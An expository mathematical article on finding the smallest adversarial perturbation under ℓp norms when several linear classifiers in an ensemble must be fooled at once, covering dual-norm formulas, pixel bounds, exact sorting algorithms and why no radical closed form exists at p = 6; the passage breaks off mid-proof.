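# Computing the smallest adversarial perturbation under a general ℓp norm when several constraints must hold at once

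## What is a minimal adversarial perturbation, and what does an ensemble add to the problem?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier misclassify it. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" and "dog" for photographs. It takes the input as a list x of d numbers (3,072 brightness values for a 32 × 32 pixel colour image), computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. With only two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the class. The decision boundary is the set of points where the output switches, because the two highest scores tie or the single score passes through zero. A perturbation r is also a list of d numbers, and adding it changes the input from x to x + r. It succeeds if x is on the correct side of the boundary and x + r is not.

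A large enough perturbation r can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so a change in the classifier's output then proves nothing. The minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest r that fools the classifier, and finding it is an optimisation problem. An ensemble is a set of classifiers that all receive the same input. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, explain that defenders like ensembles because classifiers of the same accuracy can have drastically different boundaries, so a perturbation that fools one member may not fool another. An attacker who has to fool several members needs one r that meets several conditions at once.

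### Measuring the size of a change

"Smallest" has no meaning until somebody chooses a measure of size. The usual choice is an ℓp norm. For any number p ≥ 1,

‖r‖p = (|r_1|^p + |r_2|^p + … + |r_d|^p)^(1/p),

and as p grows without limit this value approaches the largest single |r_j|, which is the definition of ‖r‖∞. For r = (3, −4) the ℓ1 norm is 3 + 4 = 7, the ℓ2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5 (ordinary Euclidean length), the ℓ4 norm is (81 + 256)^(1/4) ≈ 4.28, and the ℓ∞ norm is 4. It helps to put that vector between a more concentrated and a more even one with the same total change.

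| Change r | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 4 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 0) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| (3, −4) | 7 | 5 | 4.28 | 4 |
| (3.5, −3.5) | 7 | 4.95 | 4.16 | 3.5 |

At p = 1, concentrating a change in a few coordinates doesn't increase the norm, so the smallest perturbation that moves a score by a given amount puts the whole change into the few coordinates that affect it most. At p = ∞, only the largest entry counts. Once one coordinate has moved by 3.5, all the others can move by up to 3.5 without increasing the norm, so the smallest perturbation changes nearly every coordinate by the same amount. Between these extremes, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation changes every useful coordinate but changes the sensitive ones more, and ℓ4 already behaves much like ℓ∞. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same shift from sparse to dense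 in perturbations computed for neural networks.

These are tendencies of the minimiser, not requirements of the norm. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) took three ℓ1 attacks with a fixed limit on total change and also capped how far any one coordinate could move. Across 18 combinations of attack, image set and ordinarily trained model, the capped attacks kept a median 97% of their success, while the median largest change to a coordinate fell by 80%. The experiment measured success within a fixed limit rather than the smallest perturbation that works, so it doesn't show how much a cap would increase the true minimum.

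The table also shows that the norm of a fixed vector never increases as p increases. The minimum ℓ1.5 size of a successful perturbation is therefore at least the minimum ℓ2 size, which is at least the minimum ℓ8 size. Liang and colleagues checked their solver against this ordering, and it held on the 60 images they tried.

### Smallest change or worst damage

Two optimisation problems go under the name of adversarial attack, and Liang and colleagues give them convenient labels. The min-radius form is

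minimise ‖r‖p subject to the classifier answering wrongly at x + r.

The max-loss form fixes a budget ε in advance:

maximise the loss at x + r subject to ‖r‖p ≤ ε.

The loss increases as the classifier's answer gets worse. A common choice is the margin loss, the highest wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, which is positive exactly when the answer is wrong. The second form matches the definition in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), where a perturbation within budget ε is adversarial if it changes the predicted class. The paper also notes that the loss is generally not convex in the perturbation unless the scores are linear in the input.

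With the margin loss, the best value in the max-loss form stays below zero while ε is smaller than the minimal size and reaches zero once ε is at least that size. An exact solution of the min-radius form therefore shows, for every budget, whether an adversarial perturbation exists within it, whereas an exact solution of the max-loss form shows this for only one budget. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, give as a main reason for attacking in min-radius form that a single run yields the robust accuracy (the fraction of inputs that stay correctly classified under attack) at every threshold.

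The size of the minimal perturbation measures a model's robustness on each input, which shows where the model is fragile. Liang and colleagues found no rigorous justification for the customary budgets, such as ε = 0.03 for ℓ∞ on images with values between 0 and 1. They also note that when ε exceeds the minimal size, infinitely many perturbations can do equal damage, and different solvers return different ones. There may also be several minimal perturbations, but they all have the same size, so the measure is unambiguous.

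A fixed budget can also mislead when comparing models. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) plots, for each ε, the share of inputs whose minimal perturbation is larger than ε. Two models' curves can cross, and then which model looks better depends on the choice of ε. Moving ε away from the reference value of a standard benchmark shifted 17 defences on CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour images in ten classes) by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. The curve's accuracy depends on the minimal perturbations used to plot it, and an attack on a network gives only an upper bound on the size of each, because it finds a perturbation that works without proving that no smaller one does. The max-loss form is still useful where a real budget exists, and in adversarial training, where a model learns from damaging examples made within a fixed ε.

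### From "member i answers wrongly" to one row of Ar ≥ b

Suppose the ensemble has m members, each a linear classifier for two classes labelled +1 and −1. Member i gives the input x the score f_i(x) = w_i·x + c_i, where w_i is a vector of d weights, c_i is a constant and w_i·x is the dot product. If y is the correct label for x, member i classifies x correctly when y f_i(x) > 0.

After the perturbation it must be wrong, or at least on the boundary:

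y (w_i·(x + r) + c_i) ≤ 0.

The score is linear, so the part that depends on r separates from the part that does not:

y f_i(x) + y w_i·r ≤ 0.

Moving the first term across and changing signs gives

(−y w_i)·r ≥ y f_i(x).

Now call the left-hand vector a_i = −y w_i and the right-hand number b_i = y f_i(x). The condition reads a_i·r ≥ b_i. The normal a_i is the direction in which the score moves fastest towards the wrong answer, in the Euclidean sense, and the gap b_i is how far it has to move. Stacking the m normals as the rows of a matrix A and the m gaps in a vector b gives the joint problem:

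minimise ‖r‖p subject to Ar ≥ b.

The derivation does not depend on p, which appears only in the objective. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves the condition for one such classifier and every p ≥ 1, using the dual norm ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, to convert a gap into a distance. That proof uses a strict inequality, under which no smallest perturbation exists because a valid one can always be made smaller by moving closer to the boundary. Using ≥ instead avoids this by allowing points on the boundary, and anyone who needs a clear mistake can add a small margin to each b_i.

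A small example with two features will be useful below. The input is x = (2, 2) with label +1, and two members score an input (u_1, u_2) as 5 − u_1 and 3 − u_2. Their scores at x are 3 and 1. The recipe gives a_1 = (1, 0) with gap 3 and a_2 = (0, 1) with gap 1, so the conditions are r_1 ≥ 3 and r_2 ≥ 1. The smallest perturbation that fools both members is (3, 1), whatever p is. It is this easy to find only because each member depends on a different feature.

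### All of the conditions, or any one of them

Each row a_i·r ≥ b_i restricts r to a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. The points that satisfy every row form the intersection of these half-spaces. This intersection is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If r and s both satisfy a row, so does any weighted average of them, because its dot product with a_i is the same weighted average of a_i·r and a_i·s, which are both at least b_i. Norms are convex functions, and when a convex function is minimized over a convex set, any point that no small step within the set can improve is a global minimum.

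When a perturbation has to meet only one of several conditions, the feasible set is a union, which is generally not convex. In the small example, (3, 0) fools the first member and (0, 1) fools the second, but their midpoint (1.5, 0.5) fools neither. A search that descends from one starting point can therefore end in a part of the union that doesn't contain the smallest perturbation.

A union with few pieces is easy to handle, since one can solve each piece separately and keep the smallest perturbation. The most common case is a single classifier with C classes, where the perturbation may produce any of the C − 1 wrong classes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) splits the max-loss form this way, into one independent problem per wrong class. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) does the same for the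 min-radius form, inside each region of the input space where a network is linear. Ensembles are harder because the number of pieces can become very large.

### How the decision rule fixes the constraints

The rows of A depend on how the ensemble combines its members' scores and on the attacker's goal. The main cases for m linear members are listed below.

| What the perturbation must do | Constraints on r |
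|---|---|
| Change the sign of the averaged score, two classes | 1 row |
| Fool every member, two classes | m rows, all at once |
| Give each member a prescribed wrong label, C classes | m(C − 1) rows, all at once |
| Fool every member with any wrong labels, C classes | any one of (C − 1)^m sets of rows |
| Overturn a majority vote, two classes | the rows of any group of more than half the members |

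An average of linear scores is itself a linear score, with averaged weights, so for two classes the attacker has only one constraint to meet. This constraint is weaker than requiring every member to be fooled. In the tiny case, the averaged score at x is 2 and the condition becomes (r_1 + r_2)/2 ≥ 2. The smallest ℓ2 solution is (2, 2), of size 2.83, compared with 3.16 for (3, 1). It brings the averaged score to the boundary, but the first member still answers correctly, with a score of 1.

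This ordering holds in general, because the average is wrong whenever every member is wrong, and at least one member is wrong whenever the average is. The smallest perturbation that fools some member is therefore no larger than the smallest that fools the average, which is no larger than the smallest that fools every member. The gaps between these minima depend on the norm. In the tiny example, the three minima are 1, 4 and 4 under ℓ1, but 1, 2 and 3 under ℓ∞.

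Perdomo and Singer measured the difference on five linear classifiers of handwritten digits. They blanked a random 75% of the pixels in each member's training data to make the boundaries differ. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.3, the most accurate member scored 55% under the optimal attack on the averaged classifier and 30% under the single perturbation that fooled as many members as possible. Reducing the maximum accuracy to roughly 17% took a budget of 2.1 for the first attack and 1.57 for the second. The difference would presumably be smaller for members with more similar weights.

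A prescribed label needs more rows, because the chosen class has to beat each of the C − 1 others in that member's scores. Five members and ten classes make 45 rows, but they still form one convex problem. If each member can output any wrong label, each problem still has 45 rows, but the number of problems rises to 9^5 = 59,049. Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity, in *Attacking Model Sets with Adversarial Examples*, allow a different requirement for each model, which can be any wrong label, a fixed label, or the correct one. Requiring the correct label for some models covers an attacker who wants to fool one manufacturer's product and leave its competitors working. For a linear two-class member, this requirement gives a row with a negative b_i, which the unperturbed input already satisfies.

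To change a majority vote, an attacker has to fool only a majority of the members and can choose which ones. *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming* (2022) puts the threshold for k linear members at ⌈(k + 1)/2⌉, which is three when k is five. There are ten ways to pick three members from five, and each gives a joint problem with three constraints. The paper notes that for small k one can go through all 2^k subsets. For large k, choosing the subset becomes the hard part.

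### Constraints that come from elsewhere

A single classifier can also produce a joint problem, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Each coordinate therefore adds two rows to A, r_j ≥ −x_j and −r_j ≥ x_j − 1, or 6,144 rows for a 32 × 32 colour image. Other kinds of data have their own rules about which feature values can occur. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) adds such rules to the ℓ2 problem in a general form, and the linear ones become further rows of A.

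A targeted attack, which must produce a particular class t, is the prescribed-label case with m = 1. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) formulates it for a linear classifier that identifies bird species from described attributes such as beak shape. Each row is the weight vector of t minus that of a rival class, so 15 species give 14 rows.

When many inputs must share one perturbation r, each pair of an input and a two-class member adds a constraint. For a single linear classifier with two classes, inputs of the same class all have the same normal a, so only the constraint with the largest gap matters. Inputs of the other class have the opposite normal, and no r satisfies both a·r ≥ b_1 and −a·r ≥ b_2 when the gaps b_1 and b_2 are positive. Members of an ensemble can contradict each other in the same way, and Megyeri and colleagues warn that no perturbation of any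 size satisfies some sets of constraints.

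## Why is there a formula when only one linear constraint has to be met?

With a single row, the joint problem becomes

minimise ‖r‖p subject to a·r ≥ b.

Assume that b is positive, since otherwise r = 0 satisfies the constraint, and that a has at least one non-zero entry, so that a large enough multiple of a satisfies it. There is a formula because the best direction for r depends only on a and p, and the constraint then determines the length. The direction doesn't depend on b because multiplying r by b multiplies both its norm and its dot product with a by b. So if r is the smallest perturbation for a gap of 1, b times r is the smallest for a gap of b.

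### The smallest possible size

Hölder's inequality holds for any two vectors a and r, any p ≥ 1 and the dual exponent q:

a·r ≤ ‖a‖q ‖r‖p.

At p = 2 the dual exponent is also 2, and this is the familiar Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. At p = 1 it is ∞, and at p = ∞ it is 1. Any r that meets the constraint has b ≤ a·r ≤ ‖a‖q ‖r‖p, and therefore

‖r‖p ≥ b/‖a‖q.

The right-hand side is the single-constraint distance, and no smaller perturbation can work. The proof of Hölder's inequality helps show that some perturbation has exactly this size. For p strictly between 1 and ∞ and non-negative numbers s and t, the concavity of the logarithm gives st ≤ s^p/p + t^q/q, with equality only when s^p = t^q. We rescale the vectors so that ‖r‖p = ‖a‖q = 1 and apply this inequality to s = |r_j| and t = |a_j|. Adding over all coordinates then gives a·r ≤ Σ|r_j||a_j| ≤ 1/p + 1/q = 1.

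Equality therefore requires |r_j|^p = |a_j|^q in every coordinate of the rescaled vectors, and each r_j must have the same sign as a_j. Since q/p = q − 1, the entries |r_j| must be proportional to |a_j|^(q−1). Choosing the length so that a·r = b gives

r_j = b · sign(a_j) |a_j|^(q−1) / ‖a‖q^q.

The perturbation's dot product with a is b, because |a_j|^(q−1) times |a_j| is |a_j|^q and these terms add up to ‖a‖q^q. Its norm is b/‖a‖q, because (q − 1)p = q. The equality conditions determine every coordinate, so this is the only minimiser for such p.

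The same argument shows that ‖a‖q is the largest value of a·r over all r with ‖r‖p ≤ 1, which is the definition of the dual norm of ‖·‖p. The formula is older than the study of adversarial examples in deep learning. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) used a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in an arbitrary norm, in order to separate two sets of points by the plane with the smallest total distance to the points on its wrong side.

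### The limits p = 1 and p = ∞

Because q − 1 = 1/(p − 1), coordinates j and k of the minimiser always move in the ratio (|a_j|/|a_k|)^(1/(p−1)). For a = (3, 4), the second coordinate moves 1.33 times as far as the first at p = 2 and almost 18 times as far at p = 1.1. As p approaches 1, the change becomes concentrated in the coordinate with the largest coefficient. As p grows, the exponent approaches 0, so the ratio approaches 1. The solutions for b = 10 are as follows.

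| p | q | ‖a‖q | Smallest perturbation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 4 | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 |
| 4 | 4/3 | 5.91 | (1.35, 1.49) | 1.69 |
| ∞ | 1 | 7 | (1.43, 1.43) | 1.43 |

At p = 1, the solution moves the coordinate k with the largest |a_k| by b/|a_k| and leaves the others unchanged. At p = ∞, every coordinate with a non-zero coefficient moves by b/‖a‖1 in the direction of that coefficient's sign. Both solutions have ℓp norm b/‖a‖q, so the distance formula holds for every p from 1 to ∞.

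The minimiser may not be unique when p = 1 or p = ∞. At p = 1, this happens when several coefficients tie for the largest. The averaged classifier in the earlier two-feature example has a = (1/2, 1/2) and b = 2, so (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) all have the minimal ℓ1 size of 4. At p = ∞, it happens when a coefficient is zero. For a = (3, 0) and b = 6, the first coordinate must move by 2, while the second can move by any amount between −2 and 2 without affecting the norm or the constraint.

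### Many classes, when any wrong class will do

Suppose a linear classifier has C classes, with scores f_k(x) = w_k·x + c_k and correct class y. A perturbation succeeds once some other class k scores at least as high as y, which means

(w_k − w_y)·r ≥ f_y(x) − f_k(x).

Since meeting any one of these C − 1 constraints is enough, the smallest perturbation has size equal to the minimum over k of (f_y(x) − f_k(x))/‖w_k − w_y‖q. The inputs that the classifier assigns to class y form an intersection of half-spaces, and the attacker only has to move x out through one face. Mangasarian (1997) showed in *Polyhedral Boundary Projection* that, for a point inside any intersection of m half-spaces, the distance to the boundary in an arbitrary norm is the minimum of m easily evaluated numbers.

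The nearest wrong class can depend on the norm. This happens, for example, when one class has the constraint from the table above and another has a constraint with normal (5, 0) and gap 9.

| Wrong class | Distance, p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 4 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (3, 4), gap 10 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.69 | 1.43 |
| Normal (5, 0), gap 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The second class is nearer under ℓ1 and ℓ2, and the first is nearer under ℓ4 and ℓ∞. Picking the class with the smallest gap, the runner-up in the scores, would give the wrong answer in the last two columns.

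Under ℓ1, changing a single coordinate is enough to achieve the smallest perturbation, however many classes there are, if nothing limits how far that coordinate can move. *Minimum L1-distance projection onto the boundary of a convex set* (Tuenter, 2006) proves this for any point inside any convex set.

Su, Li and Cui (2022), in *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations*, solved the ℓ2 case for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained to leave a wide margin between classes. Their two-class solution is the formula above with p = 2, and with more classes they move the input to the nearest of the C − 1 boundaries. They also add a small amount ε to the gap so that the classifier clearly mislabels the input.

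They tested the formulas on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Training the ten-class MNIST classifier took about 36 seconds, and computing one perturbation took about 3 milliseconds. The MNIST perturbations had an average norm of 0.20, compared with 9.30 for the images. On CIFAR-10, the average norm was 0.07 for the perturbations and 29.97 for the images. In the six CIFAR-10 examples they show, the classifier relabelled every animal as another animal and every vehicle as another vehicle, as one might expect when the perturbation moves an image to the nearest class.

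A two-class machine that separated only the digits 0 and 1 was much harder to fool than the ten-class machine, with an average perturbation of 1.74. It had only one boundary, while the ten-class machine had nine around each class. But 0 and 1 also look very different, so the number of classes probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

### The same formula on a linearised network

The gradient gives a linear approximation to a neural network's scores near a given input. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, applied the duality argument to this approximation. Let L be the margin at x, the predicted class's score minus the runner-up's, and let ∇L be its gradient. They looked for a perturbation within a budget ε that makes the linearised margin negative, and showed that none exists if ε‖∇L‖q < L. The threshold for ε, L/‖∇L‖q,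 is the single-constraint distance with a = −∇L and b = L.

Since the budget ε may be too small to meet the constraint, they fixed ε and minimised the linearised margin instead. The solution has the same direction as the smallest perturbation but length ε. At p = ∞ every coordinate moves by ε, and replacing the margin with the training loss gives the fast gradient sign method, one of the first attacks on deep networks. Their later paper, *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018), adds the min-radius solution but misprints the exponent of ‖∇L‖q in the denominator as q − 1 instead of q. For a = (3, 4), b = 10 and p = 2, the printed formula gives (6, 8), which is five times too long.

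Balda and colleagues propose measuring robustness by averaging L/‖∇L‖q over a test set. This takes little computation, but it accounts for only the runner-up class, which may not be the nearest, and it uses the gradient only at x, although the gradient may grow on the way to the boundary.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, removed both weaknesses for classifiers with continuously differentiable scores. They wrote the change in f_k − f_y between x and x + r as an integral of the gradient along the straight line and applied Hölder's inequality at each point of it. For any radius R, a perturbation that makes class k overtake y must then be at least as large as the smaller of R and

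(f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / (the largest ‖∇f_k − ∇f_y‖q within distance R of x).

Taking the minimum over k gives a true lower bound, and one can choose R to maximize it. For a linear classifier the gradient is constant, and the bound equals the exact minimum. For other classifiers, the largest gradient norm is difficult to bound. They bounded it at p = 2 for Gaussian-kernel classifiers and for networks with one hidden layer, and reported that the computation required grows rapidly with more layers.

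### Adding pixel bounds

These formulas can all give pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1. Let h_j be how far pixel j can move in the direction that increases a·r, which is 1 − x_j if a_j is positive and x_j if a_j is negative. Moving a pixel the other way would increase the norm and reduce a·r, so the solution never does it.

For p strictly between 1 and ∞, pick a number λ ≥ 0 and minimise ‖r‖p^p/p − λ(a·r − b) within the pixel bounds. This splits into a separate problem for each pixel. If m is the distance that pixel j moves, the task is to minimise m^p/p − λ|a_j|m for m between 0 and h_j. The derivative is zero at m = (λ|a_j|)^(q−1), and if that value exceeds h_j, the best choice is h_j itself. Hence

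r_j(λ) = sign(a_j) · min((λ|a_j|)^(q−1), h_j).

Every pixel's perturbation is now a clipped power of the same unknown multiplier λ. If a·r(λ) = b, then r(λ) is the smallest valid perturbation. To see this, take any other s within the bounds that satisfies a·s ≥ b. Since λ(a·s − b) is non-negative, ‖s‖p^p/p is at least ‖s‖p^p/p − λ(a·s − b). This second expression is at least ‖r(λ)‖p^p/p, because r(λ) minimises it and the subtracted term is zero at r(λ).

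We still need to find λ. As λ increases from 0, a·r(λ) rises continuously from 0 to the sum of all |a_j|h_j. If this sum is less than b, no permitted image satisfies the constraint. Otherwise, we can find λ by bisection. We start with an interval that contains λ, evaluate a·r at the midpoint, keep the half in which a·r reaches b, and repeat. Each evaluation takes one pass over the d pixels, and fifty evaluations shrink the interval by a factor of about 10^15.

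For example, suppose three pixels have values (0.9, 0.5, 0.4), the normal is (4, 3, 2) and the gap is 1.7. The pixels have room to increase by (0.1, 0.5, 0.6) before they reach 1.

| p | Smallest perturbation within the bounds | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.433, 0) | 0.533 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.374 |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.274, 0.239) | 0.308 |
| ∞ | (0.1, 0.26, 0.26) | 0.26 |

Applying the unbounded formula and then clipping the result doesn't give the same answer as solving with the bounds included. At p = 2 the formula gives (0.234, 0.176, 0.117), and clipping the first entry to 0.1 lowers a·r to 1.16, well short of the required 1.7. The other two pixels have to change more to make up the difference. Croce and Hein cite this as one difference between their FAB attack, which uses the exact bounded projection, and the older DeepFool attack, which projects and then clips.

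### Replacing the search by a sort

For p = 1, 2 and ∞, Croce and Hein use an algorithm from Hein and Andriushchenko that finds the exact solution without a numerical search. At p = 2, pixel j moves by λ|a_j| until it reaches its bound at the threshold λ = h_j/|a_j|. Between successive thresholds, a·r(λ) is a straight line, so the algorithm sorts the thresholds, finds the two between which a·r reaches b, and solves one linear equation there. In the example, the thresholds are 0.025, 0.167 and 0.3. a·r is 0.725 at the first and 2.57 at the second, and b = 1.7 lies between these values, so only the first pixel has reached its bound at the solution. That pixel contributes 0.4 and the other two contribute (9 + 4)λ, so 0.4 + 13λ = 1.7, which gives λ = 0.1.

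At p = 1, the algorithm sorts the pixels by |a_j| and moves each to its bound in turn, except the last, which moves only as far as necessary. At p = ∞, every pixel with a non-zero coefficient moves by a common distance t or stops at its bound, so a·r is the sum of |a_j| min(t, h_j). This sum is again piecewise linear, and sorting the h_j locates the right piece. The last step of the printed algorithm for this case has its two sign cases swapped, so implementations should follow the proof in the paper instead.

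Sorting takes on the order of d log d operations, and the scan that follows takes on the order of d if it keeps running totals. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the sort takes roughly 36,000 comparisons. Croce and Hein note that, except for shallow models, the projection takes much less computation than running the network.

The p = 2 procedure also works for every other p strictly between 1 and ∞, although Hein and Andriushchenko state their result only for the three standard norms. With μ = λ^(q−1), pixel j moves by μ|a_j|^(q−1) until it reaches its bound, so a·r is piecewise linear in μ. Sorting the values h_j/|a_j|^(q−1) then gives the exact solution with the same order of computation.

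If the image cannot reach the hyperplane within the pixel bounds, FAB still needs a point from which to continue. Croce and Hein therefore move every pixel with a non-zero coefficient to its bound, which brings the image as close to the hyperplane as the bounds allow.

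## Why does the formula disappear when several constraints must hold at once?

With one constraint, the gap b affects only the length of the smallest perturbation and not its direction. Adding a second constraint makes the direction depend on the gaps as well. If one member's gap grows while the other's stays the same, the best direction turns towards the first member's normal. At p = 2, linear equations determine how far it turns. At p = 6, the answer can be a polynomial root that no formula built from arithmetic and radicals can express, even with two members and three features.

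### The optimality conditions

Take p strictly between 1 and ∞, and assume that some perturbation meets all the constraints. Minimising ‖r‖p^p/p gives the same r as minimising ‖r‖p and is easier to differentiate. For linear constraints, r is the minimiser exactly when it meets Ar ≥ b and there are multipliers λ_1, …, λ_m ≥ 0 such that

sign(r_j)|r_j|^(p−1) = λ_1 a_1j + … + λ_m a_mj for every coordinate j,

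with λ_i = 0 for every constraint that is not active. The left-hand side is the derivative of ‖r‖p^p/p with respect to r_j. The right-hand side is the j-th entry of u = Aᵀλ, a weighted sum of the members' normals. Since 1/(p − 1) = q − 1, solving for r_j gives

r_j = sign(u_j)|u_j|^(q−1).

These conditions suffice for the same reason as in the problem with pixel bounds. They imply that r minimises the convex function ‖s‖p^p/p − Σ_i λ_i(a_i·s − b_i) over all s. The subtracted sum is zero at r and non-negative at every s that meets the constraints, so no such s has a smaller norm than r.

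The expression for r_j is the single-constraint formula with u in place of a. The smallest perturbation that fools every member is thus also the smallest one for a single imaginary linear classifier, a weighted combination of the members with weights λ_i. Everything about r follows from the weights, and the active constraints are the equations for them:

Σ_j a_ij sign(u_j)|u_j|^(q−1) = b_i for every active i.

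### When the multipliers come out of the equations

If m = 1, then u_j = λa_j, and every term contains the factor λ^(q−1). Factoring it out of the sum gives λ^(q−1)‖a‖_q^q = b, which we can solve directly for λ.

If p = 2, the exponent q − 1 is 1 and the equations are linear in λ. Let A_S and b_S hold the rows and gaps of the active constraints. Then r = A_Sᵀλ_S and A_S A_Sᵀ λ_S = b_S, so when the active normals are linearly independent,

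r = A_Sᵀ (A_S A_Sᵀ)^(−1) b_S.

This is a closed form once we know which constraints are active. In principle, we can try every non-empty subset of the constraints and keep a solution whose multipliers are non-negative and whose perturbation r satisfies all the other constraints. With five members there are 31 subsets, and each requires solving one small linear system.

Neither simplification works for other values of p. At p = 4 the exponent is 1/3, and with two members each coordinate contributes a term with the cube root of λ_1 a_1j + λ_2 a_2j. This root can't be split into a sum of cube roots. The terms also have no common factor to take outside, because each coordinate combines λ_1 and λ_2 in its own proportion.

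### Why p = 1 and p = ∞ lead to corners

At p = ∞, one can add a variable τ for the size and minimise it subject to −τ ≤ r_j ≤ τ for every j and Ar ≥ b. At p = 1, one can add a variable τ_j for each coordinate and minimise their sum subject to −τ_j ≤ r_j ≤ τ_j for every j and Ar ≥ b. Both problems are linear programmes because their objectives and constraints are linear. The constraints define a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, and the objective reaches its minimum at one of the corners.

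A vertex is a point where enough faces meet to determine every variable, so its coordinates solve a system of linear equations. Nie and Ranestad (2008) conclude in *Algebraic Degree of Polynomial Optimization* that a linear programme with rational data has a rational solution. The solution is a ratio of polynomials in the data, but this formula changes whenever the minimum moves to another vertex. The difficulty is finding the right vertex among a possibly enormous number.

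Counting the faces at a vertex also shows what the perturbation looks like. With m constraints and no pixel bounds, some smallest ℓ1 perturbation changes at most m coordinates, and some smallest ℓ∞ perturbation moves all but at most m − 1 coordinates by the same amount. An ℓ1 attacker facing five linear members therefore never needs to change more than five pixel values, provided those values can move far enough.

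### Two members and three features

Suppose that one member uses features 1 and 3, the other uses features 2 and 3, and the problem is

minimise ‖r‖p subject to r_1 + r_3 ≥ 2 and r_2 + r_3 ≥ 3.

Feature 3 helps with both constraints, so the question is how much of the change it should carry. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, both constraints are active. Meeting only the second one at least cost gives (0, 1.5, 1.5), for which r_1 + r_3 is 1.5 instead of 2. Meeting only the first gives (1, 0, 1), which falls far short on the second. So both hold with equality, and with t for r_3,

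r = (2 − t, 3 − t, t).

The optimality conditions give r_1^(p−1) = λ_1, r_2^(p−1) = λ_2 and r_3^(p−1) = λ_1 + λ_2, since all three entries are positive. Eliminating the multipliers leaves one equation:

t^(p−1) = (2 − t)^(p−1) + (3 − t)^(p−1).

At p = 2 this is t = 5 − 2t, so t = 5/3 and r = (1/3, 4/3, 5/3). At p = 4, expanding the cubes gives

3t³ − 15t² + 39t − 35 = 0,

whose real root is t ≈ 1.509. At p = 6, expanding the fifth powers gives

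3t⁵ − 25t⁴ + 130t³ − 350t² + 485t − 275 = 0,

with t ≈ 1.5006. The table adds some other norms, and its last column gives the larger of the two single-constraint distances for later use.

| p | Smallest perturbation | Size | Larger single-constraint distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 2) or (0, 0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| 4/3 | (0.016, 1.016, 1.984) | 2.569 | 2.523 |
| 2 | (0.333, 1.333, 1.667) | 2.160 | 2.121 |
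| 3 | (0.464, 1.464, 1.536) | 1.900 | 1.890 |
| 4 | (0.491, 1.491, 1.509) | 1.786 | 1.784 |
| 6 | (0.499, 1.499, 1.501) | 1.6839 | 1.6837 |
| ∞ | (0.5, 1.5, 1.5) or (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At p = 1 and p = ∞, the table lists two vertices, and every point on the segment between them is also a minimiser.

Several of these values of p still have an exact expression. At p = 3 the equation becomes t² − 10t + 13 = 0, so t = 5 − 2√3. The cubic at p = 4 yields to Cardano's sixteenth-century formula:

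t = (5 + ∛(6√79 − 10) − ∛(6√79 + 10))/3.

At p = 5 the equation has degree four, and a general formula also exists for that degree. In this example, p = 6 is the smallest whole number for which a formula may not exist.

### Why no radical formula gives the root at p = 6

An expression in radicals is built from rational numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and roots of any whole-number order, nested to any depth. A general closed form at p = 6 would be an expression in radicals, because raising a number to the exponents that arise there, such as q − 1 = 1/5, means taking roots. It would therefore give t in the example as an expression in radicals, so proving that t has no such expression is enough to rule out a general closed form at p = 6.

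The roots of a polynomial can be written in radicals if and only if its Galois group is solvable. This group consists of the permutations of the roots that preserve all the algebraic relations between them with rational coefficients. It is solvable if it can be broken down in stages into commutative groups. A high degree alone doesn't rule out an expression in radicals. *The exact worst-case asymptotic rate of Nesterov acceleration for strongly convex optimization* (2026) gives the example of 2^(1/20), which is a radical and a root of a polynomial of degree 20.

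If the quintic doesn't factor into polynomials of lower degree with rational coefficients, its symmetries can carry any root to any other, and the number of symmetries is a multiple of 5. If some symmetry also permutes three of the roots in a cycle, that number is a multiple of 3 as well. But the solvable groups that can carry any of five roots to any other have only 5, 10 or 20 elements, and none of these numbers is a multiple of 3, so the quintic's symmetry group isn't solvable. We still need to check that the quintic doesn't factor and that such a symmetry exists.

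The quintic t⁵ − (2 − t)⁵ − (3 − t)⁵ has no rational root. It increases everywhere, because its derivative is 5 times a sum of fourth powers, so it has only one real root, t ≈ 1.5006. If t were rational, its denominator in lowest terms would divide the leading coefficient 3, and 3t would be a whole number, but 3t ≈ 4.502.

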